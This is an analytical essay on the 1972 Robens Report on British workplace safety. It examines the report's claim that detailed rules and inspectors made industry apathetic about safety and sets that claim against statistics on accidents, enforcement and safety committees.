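# The Robens Report's argument that detailed rules and inspectors make industry apathetic about safety

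## The British safety system that the Robens committee reviewed

In 1972 a British committee of inquiry under Lord Robens concluded in its report, *Safety and Health at Work*, that apathy was the most important single cause of accidents at work. Apathy here means the indifference of directors, managers and workers to safety, including the habit of leaving it to somebody else. The committee argued that detailed safety rules and the inspectors who enforced them helped to sustain this apathy by teaching employers and workers to think of safety as the state's job. It wanted more self-regulation, by which it meant that firms should assess and control their own risks within a framework of law.

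People still argue about the Robens Report because British safety law still rests on it. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 in response to the report, and the Act remains in force. Many other countries have adopted versions of the same system, as Ashton (2022) noted in *Why Robens?* on the report's fiftieth anniversary. SHP's *Robens report has 'stood the test of time'* takes its headline from a verdict given in May 2022 by Philip White, director of regulation at the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act. The report's argument has also been used outside safety. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, sent the whole report to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry into wage theft to support the view that inspection and monitoring could not fix the problem. *Accidents and Apathy*, by Sirrs, surveys four decades of the report's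 critics, from writers who thought the talk of apathy was a way of blaming injured workers to scholars who see the report as a blueprint for later deregulation.

### Rules, duty holders and inspectors

British safety law began with an Act of 1802 that limited the hours of child apprentices in cotton mills and left enforcement to visitors whom local magistrates appointed. Many of those magistrates had no interest in factories or were too close to the mill owners, and the Act achieved little. In 1833 Parliament created the first inspectorate, a government body whose officials visit workplaces, give advice and enforce safety law. Its four inspectors answered to central government and could enter any mill. The first rule about fencing machinery followed in 1844, after women had caught their clothing in the machines.

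The law then grew one trade and one danger at a time, often after a disaster. The economist Sidney Webb observed in 1910 that "each successive statute aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". By 1970 there were nine groups of statutes, covering factories, commercial premises, mines and quarries, agriculture, explosives, petroleum, nuclear installations, radioactive substances, and works that gave off noxious fumes. There were also nearly 500 subordinate instruments (regulations and orders that ministers make under powers in an Act), about half of them under the Factories Act 1961.

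Much of this law consisted of prescriptive rules, which state the exact precaution to take, such as a guard on a named type of machine. A goal-setting duty instead states the result to achieve and leaves the method to whoever bears the duty. The best-known prescriptive rule was section 14 of the Factories Act, which required factories to fence every dangerous part of their machinery securely. Like other such rules, it was easy to check, since an inspector could see whether a lathe had its guard, but it left some dangers uncovered. In 1897 judges decided that the fence had to keep the worker's body out of the machine but did not have to stop broken pieces from flying out. A worker hit by a fragment might still sue for negligence, but the factory had not broken the fencing rule. The Robens committee found it scarcely credible that Parliament had left this gap open for more than 70 years.

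Unlike the fencing rule, other sections qualified the duty with the words "reasonably practicable". This standard requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The law made a duty holder, a person or organisation, responsible for controlling each risk. In a factory this was usually the occupier, the firm that ran the place. In March 1970 Barbara Castle, the minister then in charge of factory safety, told the House of Commons that safety law was "a series of standards and requirements placing duties on occupiers or employers" (Hansard 1970, the official record of Parliament). Her inspectors enforced the standards, with the criminal courts as the last resort. Nothing in this scheme moved responsibility from the firm to the inspector, so if employers behaved as though it did, they did not get the idea from the law itself.

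Updating so many specific rules was slow. Regulations for factories, shops and offices took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, a figure Ashton draws from the report, and one set took fifteen years. Rules from 1921 for making lead compounds were still in force although industry had abandoned the process they covered.

The system also had gaps and overlaps. Five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the work in England, with local authorities covering most shops and offices. A chemical works might be subject to four Acts and several sets of inspectors, while a hospital, school or airport might be subject to none. The Department of Employment estimated that about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered. Sirrs, in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, gives a range of five to eight million; the upper figure is almost a third of the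 workforce.

Events at Dudgeons Wharf show how these boundaries could delay officials. Fire officers visited the site, where contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks, and concluded that it might legally be a factory, so they referred it to the Factory Inspectorate. The factory inspector could not tell whether the Factories Act or a set of construction regulations applied, and asked his superior. Two weeks later, before the question was settled, a tank exploded. The committee complained that officials had to ask which law applied before they could ask who knew most about the danger, though it did not claim that the legal confusion had caused the explosion.

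### How often an inspector came

The Factory Inspectorate was by far the largest of the seven, with over 700 inspectors for about 400,000 premises. It aimed to give each factory a general inspection at least once every four years, with extra visits after accidents and complaints or to check that a firm had fixed faults. Other inspectorates made visits at very different intervals, as these figures from the Robens Report show. The seventh, a team of six radiochemical inspectors, dealt mainly with registering users of radioactive material and authorising the disposal of waste.

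| Inspectorate | Inspectors, about 1971 | Places in its charge | Usual interval between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | over 700 | about 400,000 premises | four years |
| Agriculture | 44 full-time in England and Wales, plus some 420 part-time field officers | about 113,000 farms | four years at most |
| Explosives | 9 | 170 factories and magazines | one year for factories, two for magazines |
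| Alkali and clean air | 36 | about 1,700 works | six weeks to six months |
| Mines and quarries | 135 | about 4,900 mines and quarries | as little as a week at some mines |
| Nuclear installations | 46 posts | 29 sites | one month at most sites |

At one extreme, the nuclear inspectorate had more posts than sites. At the other, only some 450 of the Factory Inspectorate's 700 inspectors did general inspection work, which left each of them with nearly 900 premises. To inspect them all in four years, each would have had to complete about 220 general inspections a year, or roughly one every working day, in addition to any return visits and accident investigations.

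The manager of an ordinary factory might go years without a general inspection. If the system did encourage managers to rely on the state, it therefore did so mainly through the rules and the expectation of inspection. The state was more closely involved at a few kinds of site. Explosives factories and civil nuclear installations also needed a state licence to start or continue work.

When inspectors visited, they mostly gave advice. Sirrs describes a practice of "negotiated compliance", dating from the nineteenth century, in which inspectors persuaded employers to meet the rules and kept prosecution in reserve. The Chief Inspector of Factories defended this practice in his annual report for 1969. He wrote that permanently stationing an inspector in every works was as unthinkable as turning every fifth car on the road into a police car. He also feared that rigid enforcement would stop firms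 from asking his staff for help.

### The accident record

When the committee sat, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work and another half a million were injured. The country lost 23 million working days a year to industrial injury and disease. The death rate in factories had nevertheless fallen, from an average of 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the years 1961 to 1970. Britain also compared well with most other industrial countries, though the committee put little weight on this because each country counted differently.

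Ministers were worried that the long improvement in safety seemed to have stopped in the years just before the review. The committee wondered whether safety had reached "some sort of plateau".

| Great Britain, employees only | 1961 | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all recorded industries | 1,463 | 1,259 | 985 |
| Deaths in factories | 368 | 358 | 325 |
| Reported accidents under the Factories Act | 192,517 | 293,717 | 304,595 |
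| Reported accidents in mines and quarries | 191,208 | 209,935 | about 94,000 |
| Reported accidents, all recorded industries | 453,851 | 573,948 | 472,746 |

These numbers fit the idea of a plateau in factories, but not across British work as a whole. The committee saw no clear trend in the decade's deaths, yet the total fell by a third. About 70 per cent of the fall came from mines and quarries, railways and ships' crews, and coal mining was a shrinking industry. The number of deaths in factories barely changed.

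Reported accidents are even harder to interpret. Under the Factories Act they rose by almost a third, from 204,269 in 1963 to 268,648 in 1964, which caused alarm in Parliament. But the Ministry of Labour had recently compared accident reports with claims for injury benefit, found that firms were reporting fewer than 60 per cent of the accidents they should have, and pressed them to improve. Sirrs lists better reporting among the likely causes of the rise, together with increasing production and the hard winter of 1962–63. Deaths, which are much harder to leave unreported than sprains and cuts, rose by only 7 per cent under the same Act between those two years. Some of the increase in accidents may well have been real, but much of it was probably due to better reporting.

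The figures also omit most deaths among the millions of workers whom no safety statute covered. They exclude deaths from industrial disease, with a small exception for farming. In 1970 the state made 788 awards of death benefit for such diseases, not far short of the number of fatal accidents.

### Castle's inquiry and its chairman

The government had already tried to reform the law. In December 1967 the Ministry of Labour circulated a plan to merge the Factories Act with the Act for offices, shops and railway premises, and to extend the combined law to workers covered by neither. Two years of consultation produced little agreement. Ministers had meanwhile been urging firms to set up safety committees of managers and workers, but Castle told the Commons that only 47 per cent of factories with more than 50 workers had one.

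Going ahead with the merger would have produced, as she put it in Hansard, "one more traditional piece of legislation of the Factories Act type", and Acts of that type had not brought accidents down to an acceptable level. She asked whether the country relied too little on voluntary effort by employers and unions, whether the law could keep up with new technology, and whether it did enough to protect members of the public living near dangerous plants. She thought a small outside body could consider these questions without getting lost in the detail of existing statutes. It might also break the deadlock, since a few people could reach conclusions quickly and in a form that both unions and employers would accept.

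Castle named the committee on 29 May 1970, in a written answer in Hansard (1970). Robens chaired it, with six other members. The industrialist George Beeby and the management consultant Anne Shaw knew firms from the employer's side, and Sydney Robinson came from the trade unions. The others were the Conservative MP Mervyn Pike, the radiologist Sir Brian Windeyer and the law professor John Wood, who served as vice-chairman. Labour lost the general election three weeks later, so the committee did nearly all its work under a Conservative government.

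Victor Feather, who led the Trades Union Congress, had suggested Robens for the chair. Robens had relevant experience as a union official, a Labour MP from 1945 and, briefly in 1951, Minister of Labour. In 1960 he left Parliament to run the National Coal Board, the state corporation that employed about 99 per cent of the country's coal miners. His book *Human Engineering*, published in 1970 just as the inquiry began, said that the need for inspectors and enforcement would "virtually disappear" once managements treated safety as part of efficiency. Sirrs takes this as a sign that Robens was thinking about shifting responsibility from the state to industry before his committee had heard any evidence.

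On 21 October 1966 a heap of colliery waste above the Welsh village of Aberfan slid downhill and buried the junior school. It killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren. Robens went first to his installation as chancellor of Surrey University and arrived a day and a half after the slide. He blamed "natural unknown springs" under the tip. Johnes's *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster* points out that the springs were on the maps and village boys had played in them. The official tribunal blamed the Coal Board, which had no policy for siting tips and had spent weeks of the hearings resisting a liability it privately accepted. Robens offered to resign and the minister refused. Government papers opened in 1997 show that Robens had settled the wording of the refusal himself.

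In *Lessons from the Aberfan Disaster and Its Aftermath*, McLean (2009) calls the later appointment of Robens to reform safety law "beyond satire", though he concedes that most people consider the 1974 Act a success. Aberfan also exposed weaknesses in the system that Robens later reviewed. Mines were among the most heavily inspected workplaces in Britain, yet the disaster did not legally count as a notifiable accident because no colliery worker had died in it. McLean adds that most mines inspectors had risen through the industry and shared its outlook, so frequent visits did not guarantee independent judgment.

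The committee took evidence from 183 organisations and individuals, visited Sweden, West Germany, Canada and the United States, and published its report on 19 July 1972. Both main parties welcomed it in the Commons that day (Hansard, 1972). One Conservative backbencher, who had apparently not yet read the report, asked the Employment Secretary whether it mentioned apathy, "surely the enemy of safety in industry". The minister agreed that apathy was a problem, and added that people were just as apathetic about safety on the roads and at home, where there were no factory inspectors.

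## How the report says rules and inspectors lead to apathy

If people are careless where no factory inspector goes, as the minister's remark about roads and homes suggested, then inspectors and their rules cannot be the only cause of carelessness. The committee did not think they were, and the Robens Report gives two explanations of apathy. The better-known one is that the law itself encouraged people to leave safety to the state. The other, which comes earlier in the report and has nothing to do with law, is that serious accidents happen too rarely to keep any one person alert.

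The argument about the law runs through the report's first two chapters. In order, and with the report's paragraph numbers, it has five steps.

1. Detailed safety law keeps growing, until there is "too much law" (28).
2. The mass of law affects how people think. They become "heavily conditioned" to see safety as mainly "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies" (28).
3. Employers, managers and workers therefore do too little themselves. They look "rather too much to state intervention and prescriptions" (44), and those who create the risks make too little "voluntary, self-generating effort" (28).
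4. Many accidents happen in ways that no specific rule covers. They arise from habits of work and poor organisation, which the law has neglected (30, 31).
5. Outside regulation therefore faces "severe practical limits" as a way of raising standards further (41).

The committee called the last step its most fundamental conclusion.

Suppose a factory manager has fenced every machine that the law requires him to fence, but his fitters misuse their hand tools and nobody has shown the new recruits how to lift a load. No specific rule covers either problem. If he thinks safety means obeying the rules, he will conclude that he has finished, whereas he would go round the shop looking for hazards if he saw safety as his own job. On the committee's account, then, the wrong attitude does most of its harm where no specific rule applies.

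The fourth step does not depend on the first three. Even if the law had no effect on anyone's attitude, rules about machines would still not cover accidents caused by bad habits. The committee cited an estimate that perhaps only one in six of the most common accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation. A reader can therefore reject the psychology in paragraph 28 and still accept the conclusion in paragraph 41. The fourth step shows only that more rules would do little good, and the psychology adds a reason to think they could do harm.

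The committee saw signs of the conditioning in its own witnesses. Some had argued that standards would rise if inspectors came much more often, which the committee attributed to an "instinctive reaction" it had met many times. This suggests a vicious circle, which the committee did not spell out, in which apathy allows accidents to continue, the accidents lead to calls for more rules and inspectors, and the new rules deepen the apathy. But people may want more inspectors for other reasons. Sirrs reports that the Trades Union Congress told the committee the state was not enforcing the existing law enough. Someone can hold a firm wholly responsible for its own safety and still want an official to check on it.

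The idea predates the report. In 1961 the Chief Inspector of Factories, T. W. McCullough, complained that many employers "appear to rely on H.M. Inspectors" to deal with safety in their works, and that too many firms had no safety organisation. Six months into the inquiry, a review of the evidence recorded the Factory Inspectorate's belief that a mass of detailed law "may inhibit the natural development of self-help". Sirrs calls this virtually identical to the wording of paragraph 28, although the committee stated as fact what the inspectors had said "may" happen.

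Robens had put forward a slightly different theory in *Human Engineering*. In a passage that Ashton quotes, he wrote that safety law provoked "resentment and resistance" among managers and kept their attention on its minimum requirements. Such a manager may know that safety is his job but does only what the law demands, whereas the manager in paragraph 28 thinks the job belongs mainly to somebody else.

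### The same worry about safety officers and licences

The committee made the same claim about shifted responsibility in two other places, where the volume of law was not the issue.

Safety officers advised firms on preventing accidents. Factories had about 1,500 full-time officers and another two or three thousand part-time. Some held very senior posts, while others did little more than keep records, hand out protective clothing and look into accidents. Several witnesses wanted to raise the officers' status, and one suggestion was that the law should require every firm above a certain size to appoint an officer with prescribed duties and qualifications. Shipbuilding and construction already had a few such requirements, but the committee did not find the results encouraging. It was difficult to make sure that firms chose suitable people, and a compulsory appointment could "sometimes lead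 others to act as though their own responsibilities" had shrunk (57).

A safety officer works for the firm, so in this case responsibility moves away from managers but not to the state. The idea behind paragraph 28 therefore applies beyond government, since people may relax whenever somebody else seems to be responsible for safety.

The committee accepted safety officers as advisers to managers, and it was willing to give ministers the power to make them compulsory in particular industries. It also wanted every firm to make one of its directors responsible for overseeing safety (53). Managers are probably less likely to leave safety to a director, because he is in the chain of command and can give them orders. An officer whom the firm appoints to satisfy a regulation is outside that chain, and busy managers can easily come to treat him as the person who deals with accidents.

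The other case was licensing, which already applied to explosives factories and civil nuclear sites. Many witnesses wanted much more of it, and some proposed that every works manager should need a licence to show that he knew enough about safety. The committee objected that general criteria would mean little across very different workplaces, and that a large system would use up staff and become bureaucratic. It also said that too much reliance on licensing "might tend to encourage the notion" that the main responsibility for control lay with the licensing authorities (281).

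There is some reason to expect licences in particular to encourage apathy. An official grants a licence after considering a particular site or person, so a manager might take it as proof that somebody competent has already dealt with the danger. A rule about fencing sets out what a firm must do but doesn't certify that the firm is safe. The committee nevertheless wanted to keep licences for especially hazardous work.

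The report was much less sure about compulsory safety officers and licensing than about the mass of law. It wrote that people "are" heavily conditioned by the law, but that a compulsory safety officer "can sometimes" weaken responsibility and that licensing "might tend to" do so. Anyone who cites the report against licensing in general is relying on the most cautious of these statements.

### Four complaints about the system

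The Robens committee had four separate complaints about the system, each pointing to a different cure. The report's critics often reduced its argument to a single proposition. The Labour MP Neil Kinnock, whom Sirrs quotes, mocked it as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." Housden (1974), in *Safety or Profit*, a review of a hostile pamphlet by the sociologists Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong, similarly summarised the argument as saying that too much law had made people careless and less law would cure them. The committee did believe something like this.

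The argument about conditioning depends on the complaint about the volume of law. Ministers had issued 107 sets of regulations and orders under the Factories Act since 1960. The committee thought that the sheer mass of law affected people's attitudes, which could be true even if every rule were sensible. The obvious cure is to have fewer rules. The report later describes a related problem, that people looked at particular parts of the law and lost sight of their basic obligations because no general statement of principle stood above the detail (128). Parliament could fix that by writing such a statement, without repealing anything.

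The committee also complained that much of the law was unreadable or out of date (29). It found the language "largely unintelligible" to the managers and workers who had to follow it, and said that even inspectors had trouble finding their way through it. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a safety charity, reported that many of the questions it received from industry came from people who could not understand the law. The many outdated rules included the lead rules of 1921 and the rules for chemical works, which dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry.

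None of this has much to do with apathy. A conscientious manager may break a rule because he cannot understand it, and one who follows an obsolete rule exactly may still leave his workers in danger. The solution is to rewrite the law and keep it current. That might well make the law shorter, but a modern set of rules for petrochemical plants could easily be longer than the rules of 1922.

A third complaint was that the law dealt mostly with physical conditions, such as machine guards, lighting and ventilation, and little with how firms organised their work (30, 31). The committee thought training, consultation with workers and safety monitoring mattered just as much. According to figures it quoted, about four-fifths of the accidents that firms reported under the Factories Act had simple causes, such as handling materials, falling or misusing hand tools. Factory inspectors had been making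 the same point for years. R. K. Christy, the Chief Inspector in 1964, wrote that most such accidents happened in circumstances that legislation could not readily control. He contrasted human error with the requirement to fence a dangerous machine.

The complaint that the law says too little about training and organisation fits awkwardly with the complaint that there is too much law, since one possible response is to pass more. The committee itself proposed new legal duties for employers to consult their workers and for all but the smallest firms to write down their safety policies, although it did not want the law to prescribe the details of either. Its complaint about volume was therefore about too much law of the wrong type.

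The committee's last complaint was that people relied too much on inspectors, and it had two reasons. First, the country had hundreds of thousands of workplaces, so the committee considered the demand for much more frequent visits "manifestly impracticable" (28). Second, it thought people who expected the state to keep them safe would make less effort themselves. The practical reason would hold even if inspection greatly improved attitudes. A government could weaken that reason by paying for many more inspectors, but this would not resolve the worry about attitudes.

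Relying on inspectors is also a separate matter from having many rules. A country could have very few rules and inspect every workplace each month, or have thousands of rules and hardly anyone to enforce them. Britain was closer to the second, at least in its ordinary factories. Cutting the number of rules there would not necessarily have changed what people expected of inspectors.

### What the committee thought of inspectors' visits

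In paragraph 28, the committee wrote that apathy would persist so long as people thought that an "ever-expanding body of legal regulations" and an "ever-increasing army of inspectors" could ensure safety. It was criticising this belief, and did not say that a visit from an inspector makes a firm careless.

The committee also criticised visits directly, on different grounds. It had the strong impression that routine visits were "brief, superficial and usually unproductive" (218). They spread the inspectors too thinly and took highly qualified people to very small firms with few hazards. The committee wanted inspectors to study the accident figures and other data, then concentrate on the worst problems. It accepted that some workplaces would rightly receive fewer visits, because inspectors could use the time better elsewhere. To the extent that the state had to act as a watchdog, occasional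 spot checks would do just as well as regular tours (219).

The committee expected the right kind of inspection to improve safety. It proposed detailed safety audits and visits by teams of specialists, and it wanted inspectors to talk to workers as readily as to managers. Above all, it wanted inspectors to give skilled advice and help firms do better than the legal minimum. It did not recommend reducing their number. It believed that even the old system of rules and visits had "served us well in the past", although it admitted that this was hard to demonstrate (21). These views suggest that the committee did not think contact with an inspector weakened a firm's own efforts.

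Paragraph 28 describes an attitude that the committee thought had spread through the whole country, including firms that had not seen an inspector for years. This is easy to confuse with crowding out, which in its simplest form means that a particular firm does less for its own safety because inspectors check it. Researchers who compare inspected firms with uninspected ones can find out what visits do, but not whether the whole body of law has made everyone more passive, because both groups are subject to the same law.

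### The rarity of serious accidents

The committee gives its other explanation of apathy in paragraph 13, before it discusses the mass of law. It starts with what it calls a curious paradox. The public reacts strongly to disasters and briefly to the yearly totals of deaths and injuries. But safety depends mainly on what people do from day to day, and serious accidents are "rare events in the experience of individuals". People are even less often personally aware of industrial disease, because an illness may appear long after the exposure that caused it.

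Deaths in factories are too rare for experience to give much warning of danger. At the average rate for the 1960s, a factory with 500 workers could expect one death in about 44 years, so a manager might spend his whole career there without seeing one. A worker who takes a dangerous short cut will usually get away with it, and each time it will look a little safer. This kind of apathy can arise without state rules or inspectors. It would also explain the minister's observation about roads and homes, since most drivers and families seldom see a serious accident either.

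Having fewer rules would not cure this apathy. If Parliament had repealed half the regulations in 1972, serious accidents would have remained just as far outside most people's experience. Repeal might even have made matters worse, because many safety rules were written after a disaster, and a firm that follows them can benefit from the lessons of accidents it has not had itself.

Safer work can also add to apathy. After the long fall in the death rate, a worker in 1970 saw far fewer deaths than his grandfather had. If people learn caution mainly from the accidents around them, they will tend to become less cautious as work becomes safer. This could explain a plateau in the accident figures even if the law were not at fault.

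Because accidents were rare, the committee called for more pressure on people. If experience did not make them aware of danger, "as many specific methods as can be devised" had to be used to do so. The committee listed education, training, better information, research, publicity and, where necessary, legal sanctions. In the report's closing summary, it repeated that only "an accumulation of deliberate pressures" could overcome apathy (456).

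Blaming apathy on the number of rules suggests that the state should do less, while blaming it on the rarity of accidents suggests that somebody should do more. The two are compatible if the state gives up detailed instructions and finds other ways to keep firms thinking about safety, which is roughly what the committee had in mind. How well this would work depends on how much of the apathy came from each source, which the committee did not estimate in either paragraph. If most of it came from the rarity of accidents, cutting the number of rules could do very little to reduce it.

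### Whom the committee blamed

The committee saw apathy at every level of a firm, but it held employers more responsible than anyone else. If indifference and apathy were the greatest obstacles to safety, it wrote, "employers must first look to their own attitudes" (46). It reasoned that directors have the power and the money, and that everyone else in the firm follows their example. If directors cannot find time for safety, junior managers and workers are unlikely to care much about it. At one firm the committee visited, the board had set up regular safety audits, monthly meetings in every department and a bonus for new workers who passed a safety test. The firm's accident rate was about a fifth of the average for its industry, although one example cannot show that the board's interest was the cause.

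The committee had other criticisms of management. Too many firms treated accidents as bad luck, and few had made a serious effort to find the causes or work out the costs (47). Responsibility for safety usually became vague in middle management, and firms did too little to prepare their supervisors, who were best placed to see whether safety arrangements worked in practice (53). The committee thought workers had to accept their share of responsibility too, but could do so only if employers let them take a full part in making and checking the arrangements (59).

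Some critics took the report's talk of apathy as blaming injured workers. Sirrs answers that they often overlooked what the report says about management, which the committee found at least as much to blame. Ashton also rejects the charge and stresses that the committee wanted leadership from the top. The report's text supports both of them.

The critics' reading still has some basis in the committee's language. The committee placed the main responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them" (28), without saying how much belongs to employers and how much to workers. In paragraph 13 it called apathy the most important single reason for accidents, which can easily sound like a remark about careless victims. In the closing summary it called apathy the greatest obstacle to improvement, which points more towards the people with the power to improve things. Robens had been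 blunter in *Human Engineering*, where, as Ashton notes, he wrote that "very often the incapacitated man is responsible for his own personal tragedy", but the committee did not repeat that sentence.

The report also recognised that good intentions in the boardroom were useless if managers closer to the shop floor thought only about production (46). Nichols and Armstrong went much further, and argued that pressure to keep up production was the real cause of accidents that the committee had put down to apathy.

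## The evidence behind the diagnosis and the critics' case against it

The Robens committee's only figures on what regulations did for safety concerned one step of its argument, that many accidents happen in ways no specific rule covers. The Robens Report estimates that perhaps one in six of the common accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation, but it names no source. A survey of building sites gave firmer support. In 1966 factory inspectors monitored 140 sites for six months, during which 270 reportable accidents happened. The inspectors attributed only 50 of these, or 19 per cent, to clear breaches of regulations. They also thought that more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error (30).

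These figures show that the rules left out much of what injured people, but not that the rules were useless. When firms obey a rule, the accidents it prevents never enter the count, so most of the accidents that remain will be ones that no rule addresses. A low share of breaches can therefore mean that the rules miss the main dangers, that they work, or both. In the Lords debate on the report on 30 January 1973, Lord Drumalbyn, speaking for the government, accepted that many more accidents would have happened without the law. Hansard records that he also applied the figure of one in six to all accidents, though the committee had applied it only to the common four-fifths. The rest included accidents at machinery, which the law covered in far more detail.

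The figures also don't explain why people were careless. Suppose a foreman never trains his new recruits, and one of them drops a load on his own foot. The foreman may have thought safety was the state's job, been short of time, or never seen a serious accident. In each case no specific rule was broken, and the accident looks the same in the statistics.

### The evidence about attitudes

The committee relied on opinion for its claim that the law itself made people passive. Paragraph 28 of the Robens Report draws on some witnesses' arguments and the committee's impressions of other witnesses. It cites no study of attitudes, although the committee had received several reviews of research, which professors of psychology, sociology and ergonomics had helped to arrange (7).

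The best support for the diagnosis came from factory inspectors. In 1961 the Chief Inspector complained that many employers seemed to rely on his inspectors. His complaint is good evidence of how those employers behaved, but much weaker evidence of why. A manager might wait for the next visit because he believed safety was the inspector's business, or because he lost nothing by waiting.

The hospitals, schools and other workplaces that no safety statute covered offered a rough way to test the theory. If a mass of law discouraged people from making an effort, these workplaces should have organised their own safety better than similarly dangerous factories did. In its opening chapter, the committee treats them only as a gap in the law. A comparison would have been difficult, because the official figures left out most of their accidents. The committee also called the psychological effect of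 the law "all-pervading", so people in unregulated workplaces might have absorbed the same attitude. But if the effect reached everybody, there was no unaffected group to use for comparison, which makes the claim very hard to test.

Coal mining fits the theory badly, because miners did a great deal of checking themselves in an industry full of official inspectors. They had held a legal right since 1872 to appoint representatives to inspect their pits, and in 1970 these representatives made over 5,500 inspections (60). The committee found that they worked closely with managers and the state's inspectors. Mining may be a poor guide to ordinary factories, however, because it had one dominant employer and dangers that nobody could ignore.

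The diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with how often firms broke the rules, since a manager who thinks that safety means obeying the rules should at least obey them. Factory inspectors told the committee that they rarely visited a workplace without finding several breaches for which they could have prosecuted (259). Many firms ignored even the duty to report accidents. According to Sirrs, after discovering this in 1962, the Ministry of Labour sent factories a leaflet reminding them of the duty. Two years later firms were still failing to report 40 per cent of the accidents they should have, and factories with fewer than 100 workers were failing to report half. Some managers probably did not understand the law, which is a different fault from relying on it too much.

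### Where rules and threats seemed to work

Some of the best evidence in favour of regulation comes from the Robens Report itself. Accidents at power presses, which stamp and shape metal, were usually serious and often led to amputation. Ministers introduced special regulations for these machines in 1965. Reported accidents at the presses concerned fell by more than two-thirds, from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee said nobody could demonstrate a direct causal connection, but it called the figures "strong prima facie evidence" that regulations could be effective in certain circumstances (144).

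A general improvement in factory safety cannot account for the fall, because reported accidents under the Factories Act as a whole were higher in 1970 than in 1964. But firms may have bought safer presses or used fewer of them, and a comparison of two years cannot rule this out. The committee also accepted the case for making farmers fit protective cabs to tractors. The regulations requiring them had taken effect only in 1970, but similar ones had worked well abroad.

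The fall in power press accidents is also evidence against the view that rules about physical hazards had little left to achieve. The Chief Inspector of Factories, John Plumbe, wrote in his report for 1969 that industry was already preventing a very large number of the accidents that physical safeguards could readily prevent. Yet there were over 300 fewer accidents a year after new rules for a single type of machine. A defender of paragraph 28 could reply that firms guarded their presses and went on neglecting everything else. That is possible, but the rule would still have done good where it applied, even if it encouraged some apathy elsewhere, and the committee had no way to compare the two effects.

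The history of safety committees is more directly relevant, because it concerns what firms did for themselves. Governments had encouraged firms to set them up since 1927, and a national council of employers and unions asked for more of them in 1956. According to Sirrs, a 1964 survey found that the largest firms had fewer committees than in 1956. In July 1966 the Ministry of Labour warned that it would seek powers to compel firms unless they made satisfactory progress. The number of factories with a safety committee then rose from 5,826 in 1966 to 9,487 in 1969, a rise of 63 per cent. (Sirrs gives 69 per cent because he prints the later figure as 9,847.) The Robens committee itself noted that the increase followed political initiatives and talk of legislation (61).

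In 1965 the British Employers' Confederation, the forerunner of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), argued that a legal requirement would undermine voluntary efforts and encourage firms to do no more than the law demanded. But firms did more once they expected the state to step in, making progress in three years that a decade of encouragement had not produced. This evidence is not conclusive, because firms were responding to the prospect of a law rather than to an actual one, and some may have acted precisely to keep legislation away. Some of the new committees may also have done very little, and the Robens committee accepted that there was no credible way to measure how such arrangements affected safety from day to day (68).

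### What it cost to break the law

Factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits in 1970 and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences (259). That is at most about one offence for every hundred visits, although inspectors found breaches nearly everywhere they went. Magistrates could impose fines of up to £300 for certain offences under the Factories Act, but the average fine was £40. The Robens Report remarks that even the smallest firm was unlikely to find this onerous (258).

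If each of those prosecutions had ended in an average fine, the fines would have totalled less than £120,000, or about 40p per visit. Almost any safety measure would have cost a firm more than that. Inspectors told the committee that bad publicity in the local press also deterred firms, but it could do so only if prosecution was a real possibility, and for most firms it was very unlikely.

The committee also described a London asbestos firm whose workers won very substantial damages in 1970 for asbestosis, a lung disease. Factory inspectors visited the premises many times between 1953 and 1968, when the premises closed. The inspectors had long known that conditions were unsatisfactory, and they successfully prosecuted the firm in 1964. But in those 15 years they apparently never asked a court to order the firm to put things right or to restrict the work (267).

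The Factories Act allowed inspectors to apply to a court for an order stopping dangerous work or requiring improvements, but in 1970 they made only 12 such applications in the whole country. The committee explained that inspectors seldom used these powers because they were too narrow, often too drastic for the case, and unfamiliar to the inspectors. The asbestos case is hard to blame on too much law, because the inspectors knew about the danger and had a legal remedy that they did not use.

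The report's early chapters describe a law that so dominates people's thinking about safety that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but its chapter on enforcement describes one that firms routinely break and are seldom punished for breaking. These accounts could both be true if managers vaguely assumed that the state was looking after safety but never expected it to punish them. But it is just as plausible that managers took little notice of the law because they were rarely punished under it.

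### Where the idea came from

Sirrs traced the diagnosis through the committee's papers in the National Archives and found that much of it came from the people who ran the existing system. The committee's staff were civil servants on loan, working under Matthew Wake of the Department of Employment, which included the Factory Inspectorate. They arranged meetings, processed the evidence and wrote briefing notes, and the department also supplied background papers.

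Plumbe addressed the committee on 21 July 1970, less than a month after its first meeting. He told it that his inspectors' enforcement work was bringing diminishing returns, and that if they prosecuted more often, each case would make less impression on the public. The inspectors saw the law as something to keep in the background while they persuaded employers. Sirrs writes that the committee never examined this belief critically. A staff note that November recorded the inspectors' suspicion that a mass of law might inhibit self-help.

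The CBI, the main employers' body, similarly argued that the growth of safety law had obscured everyone's basic common-law duty to take reasonable care. It wanted a new Act of general principles, and it told the committee in September 1970 that compulsory consultation with workers was "a contradiction in terms". Robens, the committee's chairman, had already written in *Human Engineering* that regulation encouraged people to see safety as the government's responsibility. So Robens, the largest inspectorate and the CBI all held some version of the idea within months of the inquiry's start.

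The Trades Union Congress (TUC) held the opposite view. C. R. Dale, the secretary of its committee on industrial welfare, gave evidence on 18 August 1970. He denied that there were too many detailed rules and wanted to keep them because general ones were harder to enforce. The TUC wanted to address weak enforcement with more inspectors and bigger fines.

Sirrs concludes that the committee quickly dismissed this case. By 19 January 1971 it had decided that Britain needed a single new Act, that people had to take more responsibility, and that legislation could achieve only so much. Its visits to Sweden, West Germany and North America began only in March. But the committee did not side with employers on everything. The Robens Report recommends considerably higher maximum fines, as the TUC had wanted, and a legal duty to consult workers.

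The committee rejected the unions' explanation of the problem. Its own theory was difficult to argue with, because under it a witness's complaint about too little inspection counted as further proof that people had been conditioned to rely on rules and inspectors.

The idea could still be true. The inspectors had seen more factories than anybody else, and they may well have been right about the employers they met. But their situation influenced their view. They had too few staff to enforce the law strictly and had long relied on persuasion, so they had a motive to believe that strict enforcement would do no good.

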